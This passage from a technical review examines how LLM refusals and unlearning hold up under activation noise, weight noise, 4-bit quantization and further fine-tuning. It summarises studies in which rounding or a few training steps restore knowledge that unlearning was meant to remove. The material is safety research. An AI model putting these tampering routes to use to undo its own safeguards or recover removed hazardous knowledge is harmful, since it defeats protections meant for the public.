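using the largest $\lambda$ up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of its original value.

| Model | $\lambda$ | PASR on ASABench | School mathematics | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
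| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The defence more than halved the failure rate of two models at their worst layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved little, probably because using a larger share of the new weights would have reduced its accuracy too much. The worst layer changed in all three models (for example, from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen). Failure rates also fell at neighbouring layers, so the training did not simply move the weakness there.

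ASABench contains only 100 different prompts, repeated across layers and models, so its training and test portions may share many of them. Results on other prompts are therefore more informative. On the remaining 420 AdvBench prompts, the ASR fell from 7.4% to 1.9% for Qwen, from 21.4% to 18.3% for the smaller Llama and from 45.5% to 44.5% for the larger one. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the ASR fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen and by about four points for each Llama model. The paper does not say whether the models received noise in these tests.

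It is also unclear whether the noise caused the improvement. Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same safe answers without noise, so some or all of the benefit could come from extra training on refusals. They did not measure needless refusals either.

Latent adversarial training is a stricter version of the same idea. Instead of random noise, it trains against the most damaging activation change that a search can find within a set limit. With $\ell$ as the loss on the desired answer, the two objectives are

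$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(h+\delta)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \min_\theta\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(h+\delta).$$

As the linear example showed, random noise has to be far longer than the worst shift to weaken a refusal by the same amount. The second objective can therefore use much shorter shifts, but it requires searching for a damaging shift during training. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that researchers run this search on activations instead of text because tokens are discrete, so gradients cannot be used directly to find a damaging prompt.

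*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added latent adversarial training to ordinary refusal training for Llama-2-7B-chat. It tested the model on direct requests, five kinds of jailbreak, general knowledge and conversation. It also measured how often the model complied with harmless requests, which would show if the model had become safer only by refusing more.

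Training against one set of shifts may leave a model vulnerable to others. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) compared latent adversarial training with supervised safety training and with adversarial training on embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. In Llama-2-7B, latent adversarial training concentrated the representation of refusal. The resulting model better resisted disruptive directions calculated from other models, but was more vulnerable than either alternative to one calculated from its own activations.

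## One model under rounding, weight noise and activation noise

The experiments on weight noise and activation noise used different models, prompts and judges, so their results are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues applied weight noise, activation noise and quantization to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests each time. Quantization matters most in practice. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, not the models that developers evaluated.

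### Three perturbations and one set of tests

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If a group of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.07, the 16 values lie 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. If one unusually large weight extends the range to 0.67, the spacing for the whole group grows to 0.05, and 0.034 becomes 0.02. Activations often contain such outliers, so rounding them can cause large errors. Liu and colleagues tested one copy of the model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and another with both in 4 bits.

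Liu and colleagues tested safety with 300 of the 400 text prompts in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), leaving out the 100 about copyrighted text. General accuracy is the average accuracy on 11 standard tasks.

| Perturbation | Perplexity | General accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
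| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
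| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The activation-noise levels come from matching these rows with later results in the same paper. The weight-noise settings have no clear unit. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would overwhelm weights that are mostly smaller than 0.1, so the settings must stand for much smaller values. The same setting may also stand for different values in different parts of the paper, which reports perplexities of 22.5 and 12.4 for two nearly identical versions of Qwen2 at a setting of 2.

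### Does safety fail before general ability?

Rounding only the weights comes closest to causing a failure specific to safety. It roughly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) measured by the HarmBench classifier, while perplexity rose by 9% and general accuracy fell by 2.5 points. But the doubling looks large partly because the starting rate was low. The share of safe answers fell from 89.3% to 79.0%, a relative drop of about 12%.

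A fair comparison needs general accuracy on a similar scale, which requires knowing what a useless model would score. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits wrecked Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the other model in the paper. Its perplexity rose to 3,232 and its accuracy on the same tasks fell to 31%. With 31% as the floor, the losses for Llama-3 are:

| Perturbation | Ability above the floor lost | Safe answers lost, HarmBench classifier | Safe answers lost, Llama Guard 3 |
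|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 32% | 17% | 31% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 22% | 7% | 15% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 44% | 14% | 59% |

According to both classifiers, rounding the weights damaged refusals more than general ability, while weight noise damaged general ability more. For activation noise and for rounding that includes activations, which of the two was damaged more depends on the classifier.

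### Why the classifiers disagree

The three safety measures count different things. HarmBench's classifier counts an answer only if it is an unambiguous and substantial example of the requested harm. Llama Guard 3 labels text safe or unsafe using 14 hazard categories, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. The refusal-phrase check counts every answer that lacks a stock refusal, including gibberish.

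The three measures differed most on the wrecked Qwen2 model. Its ASR was 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72% by Llama Guard and 100% by the refusal-phrase check. Llama Guard evidently labels much broken text as unsafe, so its 63% ASR for Llama-3 under the strongest activation noise probably overstates the harm.

HarmBench compared several measures with human labels. Its classifier agreed with the labels 93% of the time, the refusal-phrase check 70% and the first version of Llama Guard 67%. Llama Guard 3 is newer and may do better. HarmBench also found that the length of the model's replies could change refusal-phrase results by up to 30%. The HarmBench classifier is the best of the three for measuring usable harm.

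On that classifier, Qwen2's ASR changed little until the model broke completely. It was 29.7% without perturbation, 27.7% with 4-bit weights and 24.9% under the strongest weight noise. Under the strongest activation noise it was 33.9%, even though general accuracy fell from 68.4% to 57.0%. Qwen2 started out much less safe than Llama-3, but its refusals were more stable.

### Repair with zeroth-order steps

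Liu and colleagues propose a repair with two stages. They first gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization, which uses values of the loss and never computes its gradient directly. It draws a random direction $v$, shifts the weights a little way forwards and backwards along it, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v,\qquad v\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

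Suppose a model has two weights and the true gradient is $(3,1)$. Along $v=(1,1)$ the slope is 4, and multiplying it by $v$ gives the estimate $(4,4)$. Along $v=(1,-1)$ the slope is 2, which gives $(2,-2)$. The average of the two estimates is $(3,1)$, the true gradient. The paper's pseudocode also multiplies the estimate by the number of weights $d$, which would be right for directions of length 1 but not for the Gaussian directions it uses.

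Averaged over many random directions, the estimate approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of $f$ over a small neighbourhood of the weights. Following it leads, in principle, towards weights whose neighbours are also safe, but each estimate is very noisy. Liu and colleagues used eight random directions per update on a model with 8 billion weights, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient should be about $\sqrt{8/(8\times10^9)}\approx0.00003$, and nearly all of each step is random movement. The method added only 152 seconds to 1,147 seconds of ordinary training, with a third of the peak memory.

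In the full version, the zeroth-order steps change only the layers where perturbations do most damage. Liu and colleagues perturbed one layer $\ell$ at a time and measured how much the safety loss rose:

$$S(\ell)=S_{\text{noise}}(\ell)+\lambda\,S_{\text{quant}}(\ell).$$

$S_{\text{noise}}$ is the rise after adding noise to the layer, $S_{\text{quant}}$ is the rise after rounding it, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In Llama-3, this selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31.

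### What the theorem assumes

The paper's measure of fragility is the robustness gap, the average rise in loss under weight noise of scale $\rho$:

$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta)=\mathbb E_v\big[f(\theta+\rho v)\big]-f(\theta).$$

The gap between the noisy and unperturbed losses can shrink even as the model gets worse, because the unperturbed loss can rise more than the noisy loss. If the unperturbed loss rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the noisy loss from 0.50 to 0.55, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

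Liu and colleagues prove that one zeroth-order step reduces the expected gap under certain conditions. Ordinary training must have brought the gradient of $f$ to exactly zero, the gradient must not change too abruptly, and the smoothed loss must still have a slope. Let $G$ be the length of the smoothed loss's gradient, $V$ the expected squared length of the estimate, $h$ the limit on how fast the gradient changes, and $\eta$ the step size. On average, the step lowers the smoothed loss by at least $\eta G^2-\tfrac12h\eta^2V$. It can lower the unperturbed loss by at most $\tfrac12h\eta^2V$, because that loss starts with zero slope. Subtracting gives

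$$\mathbb E[\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta_{\text{new}})]\le\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta)-\eta G^2+h\eta^2V,$$

so the gap shrinks if $\eta<G^2/(hV)$.

A step this small also lowers the noisy loss on average, which rules out the bad example above. But part of the reduction can come from a higher unperturbed loss, since any small step away from a strict minimum of the unperturbed loss raises it.

A hundred steps of training are unlikely to bring the gradient to zero. If it stays nonzero, both losses can fall together while the gap grows. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the curvature is the same everywhere nearby, because the smoothed loss then also has zero slope. The paper's explicit limit on the step size relies on a doubtful bound for the variance of the estimate, $64d\beta^2L^4$, where $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant. For a loss with a constant slope of 1 along one weight, the variance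 is $d+1$ for any $\beta$, but at $\beta=0.001$ the bound is only about $0.00006d$. The argument still works with the true variance $V$, but the permitted step may be far smaller than the paper's formula gives.

### Separating the two gains

The table gives Llama-3's ASR after each stage, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The last two columns come from a comparison in which Liu and colleagues chose the layers with SNIP and WANDA, two scores that other researchers designed to decide which weights to prune.

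| Perturbation | Original | Ordinary training | Then zeroth-order, all layers | Fragile layers | SNIP layers | WANDA layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
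| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.3% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights and activations, it cut the number of harmful answers from 77 to 44 out of 300, a difference of more than three standard errors. The zeroth-order steps on fragile layers cut the number further, to 37. This second drop is 2.3 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 2.8 points if the two sets of answers are independent.

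Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but its result depends on how many individual verdicts changed. If eight answers became safe and one became harmful, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 18 became safe and 11 became harmful, it would do so about 27% of the time. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding, which hardly affects a model, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, or 9 to 30 out of 300, so the gain is probably within the range of chance. Llama Guard shows a larger gain, from 25.0% to 17.7%, slightly more than two standard errors.

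The comparison of layers casts further doubt on the gain. All three versions had almost the same perplexity and identical ASRs without perturbation, but with 4-bit weights and activations their ASRs ranged from 12.3% to 19.3%. Two did worse than the model that had received no zeroth-order steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers matters, but it is also possible that tiny differences in the weights changed which way many of them were rounded, and that the version with fragile layers did well by chance. Repeating the refinement with several random seeds would help settle this.

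A change in storage format may be a simpler explanation for the gain under weight noise. The gain was the same whichever subset of layers the method changed, but absent when it changed all layers. The paper lists the versions with selected layers as stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

Liu and colleagues also compared the zeroth-order steps with 10 more steps of ordinary training. Averaged over the three safety measures, the zeroth-order steps gave a lower ASR under every perturbation. This is the right comparison, but the differences are again small and come from single training runs. On Qwen2, ordinary training cut the unperturbed ASR from 29.7% to 11.0%. The zeroth-order steps left it at 11.0% and lowered the ASR under the strongest activation noise from 13.9% to 11.7%.

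### Is rounding just another kind of noise?

In Llama-3, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits had nearly the same effect on accuracy and on both classifiers as activation noise of 0.10. Kaya tested more directly whether rounding acts like noise, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Two of them changed significantly after 4-bit rounding of the weights, in opposite directions:

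- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% before rounding.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% before. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

Kaya then computed the rounding error $E$, which is the rounded weights minus the original weights $W$, and built models with weights $W+aE$. The rounded model has $a=1$, and $a=-1$ gives an error of the same size in the opposite direction. The reversed error changed both models' compliance rates in the opposite direction from rounding, by 3.0 and 3.7 percentage points, although neither change was significant on its own. Half the rounding error was enough to make Llama comply 5.8 points less often,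 but it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless text.

Six random errors of the same size had average effects close to zero in both models. The effect of rounding on refusals therefore depends on the particular errors, so rounding is not interchangeable with noise. But individual random errors could still have large effects. In Llama, the six random versions ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Since a single perturbation of this size can shift the ASR by several points in either direction, there is another reason to distrust a gain of 2.3 points from one training run.

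### Why studies of quantization disagree

Studies of different rounded copies disagree, as expected if each copy has its own errors. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models with AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to decide how to round. The ASR stayed the same or fell in seven of them. The clearest deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before rounding, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

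Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found a more worrying result after testing 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers improved or stayed within two points of the original. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, both of which rely on sample text. Refusals fell most in Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. That score measures similarity to reference texts, and such a large rise suggests that rounding changed the model's answers considerably. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models locally, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to the study's main judge. Kaya also found no significant change with that format.

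The safest method also varies from model to model. In Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), a 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before, while AWQ lowered its share of safe answers from 93.1% to 89.5%. For Mistral-7B, QUIK was the worst 4-bit method and AWQ the best. Five linguists also rated Llama's answers. They judged 7.4% unsafe for the original model, 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK version and 13.5% for a 2-bit version made with another method. They put 6.3% of the 2-bit version's answers in a separate category for gibberish.

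Some large increases in ASR reported after rounding come partly from other changes to the model or the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, report an ASR of 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. But they sampled the rounded model's answers more randomly, and that change alone raised the original's ASR to 29.8%. Other methods in their comparison fine-tune the model while rounding it. With one of these, the ASR was 18.5% when the fine-tuning examples were harmless and 77.4% when they were harmful, so fine-tuning caused much of that damage.

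### Rounding the model's stored activations

Models also store two activation vectors from attention, a key and a value, for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only these vectors in 11 models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance.

Rounding affected safety and general ability differently in each of three models. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, while its perplexity rose to 31. In Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals and language ability both broke down at 6 bits.

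Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to outliers. If a whole layer shares one scale, its largest coordinates determine the spacing between rounded values, and smaller coordinates lose most of their detail. Giving each coordinate its own scale removes a share $1-R_S^2/R^2$ of the squared rounding error in the coordinates that matter for refusals, where $R_S$ is their typical range and $R$ is the largest range in the layer. If $R_S$ is a tenth of $R$, separate scales remove 99% of the error. If it is nine-tenths, they remove only 19%, and it is better to leave the layer unrounded. Xu and colleagues used 20 prompts to identify which case applied to a model, and the matching remedy restored up to 97% of the lost refusals.

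## Unlearned knowledge under rounding and further training

After unlearning, a model may behave as if it had never seen the forget set, either because the knowledge is gone from its weights or because it is still there but the model no longer uses it. Rounding the weights adds no information about the forget set, so if the knowledge returns after rounding, unlearning had not removed it.

### What rounding brings back

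Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made language models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They used gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), each with or without a term to protect performance on the retain set. This term was either the ordinary prediction loss or a KL penalty. Models unlearned with a protective term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised the average to 83%.

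The table shows the results for the books on a scale from 0 to 100, at full precision and after 4-bit rounding. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the books matches the original text. The other columns show scores for the model's answers to questions about the books and about the retain set, which came from a fan site.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Questions on the books | Questions on the retain set |
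|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction loss | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

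Rounding to 8 bits changed verbatim recall by less than one point in all four unlearned models. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ brought back about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did. Gradient ascent without a protective term scored zero throughout only because it had destroyed the model.

Judging by the last column, rounding seems to return the unlearned models to something close to the original model. Before rounding, the four unlearned models scored between 33.7 and 58.6 on the retain set. Afterwards they all scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the original model's 50.5 after rounding.

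The retrained model is a better baseline than zero, because it can answer some questions about the books without being trained on them. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty ended at 34.6 on these questions, compared with 24.1 for the rounded retrained model and 36.8 for the rounded original, so it regained 83% of the gap between those two models. But gradient ascent with the prediction loss recovered little verbatim recall, ending only 4.3 points above the retrained model.

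### Why small changes disappear

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The 16 values of a 4-bit number then lie $0.2/15\approx0.013$ apart. If unlearning raises a weight by 0.001, the rounded value changes only if the weight was less than 0.001 below a boundary. For evenly spread weights, this is true of

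$$\frac{0.001}{0.2/15}=7.5\%.$$

The other 92.5% round to the same value as before unlearning. With eight bits, the 255 gaps are each about 0.0008 wide, so a change of 0.001 always crosses a rounding boundary. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes unlearning that anticipates rounding, gives the same explanation for changes smaller than half a step.

This explains the difference between 4 and 8 bits, but perhaps not why almost all of the knowledge returns. The 7.5% of weights that do change move by a full step of 0.0133, so the average change over all weights is still 0.001. A layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so much of the intended effect could survive, mixed with noise. The knowledge may return partly because unlearning relies on a precise pattern of changes, which the noise disrupts.

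Making larger weight changes during unlearning can keep rounding from restoring the removed knowledge, but it can also harm the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model where the forget loss had the largest gradients. For NPO with the prediction loss, this cut verbatim recall after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to zero, but the retain-set score fell from 53.2 to 43.2. For gradient ascent with the same prediction loss, full-precision accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

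### How quickly knowledge returns

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of changes in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one public model brought the total to 65 models. The methods targeted biology knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover facts that are related to dangerous work but not dangerous themselves, and guessing gives a score of 25%.

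They tested each model in 11 ways. Five searched for prompts that draw out the knowledge, and the other six changed the model internally. Two of these shifted activations, one removed weights, and three trained the model further, either on harmless text or on biology papers. The table shows the best version from each method, with accuracy in percent. The last column combines forgetting with general ability and is 1 for perfect unlearning.

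| Method | After unlearning | Strongest prompt | Strongest internal change | MMLU | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 0.95 |
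| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.09 |
| PullBack and proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 0.85 |

Most of the methods withstood the prompt searches well, but further training undid nearly all of them with at most 16 updates and 128 examples. A single update raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it left the model barely able to converse.

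Some of this accuracy may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same benchmark, so a rise from 25% to 40% could come from better guessing. But accuracy ended well above 46% for seven of the eight methods, at 57% or more, and the model is unlikely to have learned that much biology from scratch from so few examples.

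Che and colleagues also tested whether changes to a model's internals can help estimate how much knowledge undiscovered prompts might recover. The stronger of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt search on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that the defences' developers had not seen, and further training recovered at least as much as that attack on 60 of the 65. Further training therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much prompts might recover.

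Testing with internal changes is less useful for predicting exact rates. The researchers tried to use four other test results to predict each model's worst result under prompt searches. Allowing tests with internal changes among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, so the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%. Part of this gain may come from having more tests to choose from. The 65 models are also far from independent, because most are successive versions from eight training runs on one original model.

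### Unlearning against the worst nearby change

Sharpness-aware unlearning prepares a model for further training by simulating a small amount of it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply the worst-case step used in ShaPO to the forget loss $\ell_f$, while the retain loss $\ell_r$ stays as it was:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

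The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on the biology questions in WMDP after unlearning that part of the benchmark and then training again on a few examples from the forget set. Lower accuracy is better. The random-noise version averages the forget loss over random weight changes instead of using the loss under the worst change.

| Method | After unlearning | 20 examples, once | 60 examples, once | 20 examples, three times | MMLU |
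|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO, worst-case step | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO, random noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |

The worst-case step slowed the return of the knowledge, but 60 examples still restored most of it. The step also helped when the further training used news, mathematics or film reviews. All three models had lost much of their general ability, judging by the score of about 57% that the same model got on MMLU after RMU.

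The radius $\rho$ was 0.01. In a model with 7 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.00001 moves them a Euclidean distance of about 0.84, or 84 times that radius. Realistic training therefore soon moves the weights outside the region that the method covers. The method can still help if the loss stays flat beyond this radius, but the objective does not ensure this. When Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.1, it interfered with the unlearning itself.

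Sharpness-aware unlearning has done less well in longer tests. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed Korean from a small bilingual model, and multiplication and division from another model. The sharpness-aware versions lost much of their advantage after 500 steps of further training.

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used the worst-case step to stop two image-describing models from mentioning objects that were not in the picture. After further training on 140 examples of the old mistakes, LLaVA's share of faulty captions barely changed with the worst-case step (34.4% before and 34.6% after), but rose from 41.8% to 48.9% with ordinary unlearning. mPLUG-Owl's share rose even with the worst-case step, from 37.3% to 45.8%, but it rose more with ordinary unlearning, from 43.6% to 59.1%.

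Theoretical work also gives some reason to doubt that flatness makes forgetting thorough. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers. Sharpness-aware training normally keeps a network from memorizing noise, but they proved that in a simple network this protection is lost for the data to be forgotten. Their best method made the loss flatter for retained images and deliberately sharper for forgotten ones. They did not study language models, and forgetting particular images thoroughly is a different aim from resisting later training.

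### Simpler optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns a loss into weight updates. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning losses and changed only the optimizer. They found that rules which use less information often give more durable unlearning. Adam, the usual choice, uses the full gradient. signSGD keeps only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount $\eta$:

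$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_t).$$

Zeroth-order optimization, which Liu and colleagues used to refine refusals, uses only values of the loss. Lang and colleagues also built a hybrid that switches between Adam and zeroth-order updates every 20 to 50 steps and ends with zeroth-order updates. They reason that Adam unlearns accurately, while the noisy zeroth-order updates lead to weights that tolerate disturbance.

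The next table shows results for NPO on the Harry Potter books before and after 4-bit rounding. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense where random guessing scores 25%.

| Optimizer | Verbatim recall | Questions on the books | Questions on the retain set | HellaSwag, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 | 31.0 |
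| Adam, worst-case step | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 | 29.7 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 | 35.8 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 | 44.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 | 28.4 |

A model that had never seen the books should score about 14 on verbatim recall and 29 on the questions, but the hybrid scored zero on both. It probably suppressed anything related to the books, and its common-sense score fell almost to the level of guessing.

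The news articles provide better evidence. With the hybrid, verbatim recall was 8.9 before rounding and 8.4 after, while with Adam it rose from 0.9 to 34.0. The hybrid's HellaSwag score fell only from 56.2 to 49.7. But when gradient difference replaced NPO, rounding raised the hybrid's verbatim recall from 9.2 to 19.0.

The hybrid also resisted 100 steps of further training on the forget set better than Adam or the worst-case step did. On WMDP, pure zeroth-order updates eventually resisted it even better, but they had removed less knowledge initially.

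The learning rate may matter as well as the type of optimizer. On the books and news articles, Lang and colleagues chose learning rates of up to 0.00005 for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, compared with at most 0.00001 for Adam. Larger updates could have moved the weights further, and the rounding example shows that larger changes survive better. Running Adam at the higher rate would help separate the two effects. The evidence so far comes from the group that introduced sharpness-aware unlearning for language models.

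### Changing the directions that training neglects

The size of the weight change made by unlearning matters less for resisting further training than for surviving rounding. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model can move far from its original weights and still easily relearn the forgotten knowledge if the changes fall on weights that matter mainly for retained knowledge. A smaller change can last if it is concentrated on weights that the forgotten knowledge depends on.

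The best-supported result of 2026 applies a similar idea to activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured the directions in which activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes activations along these. Further training often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor directions. Their simplified theory gives the share that $T$ steps reverse along direction $k$ as

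$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If 90% of the change along a direction with variance 100 has returned, the formula predicts that only 2.3% has returned along a direction with variance 1.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the average activation and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with two losses, RMU and MLP breaking. MLP breaking makes the outputs of feed-forward layers perpendicular to their old values. They also tested an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from the gradients.

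Their test distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it again. They split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible and unlearned both from Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained the model on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions about computer security, where the original model scored 57.6%, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1%.

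| Method | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

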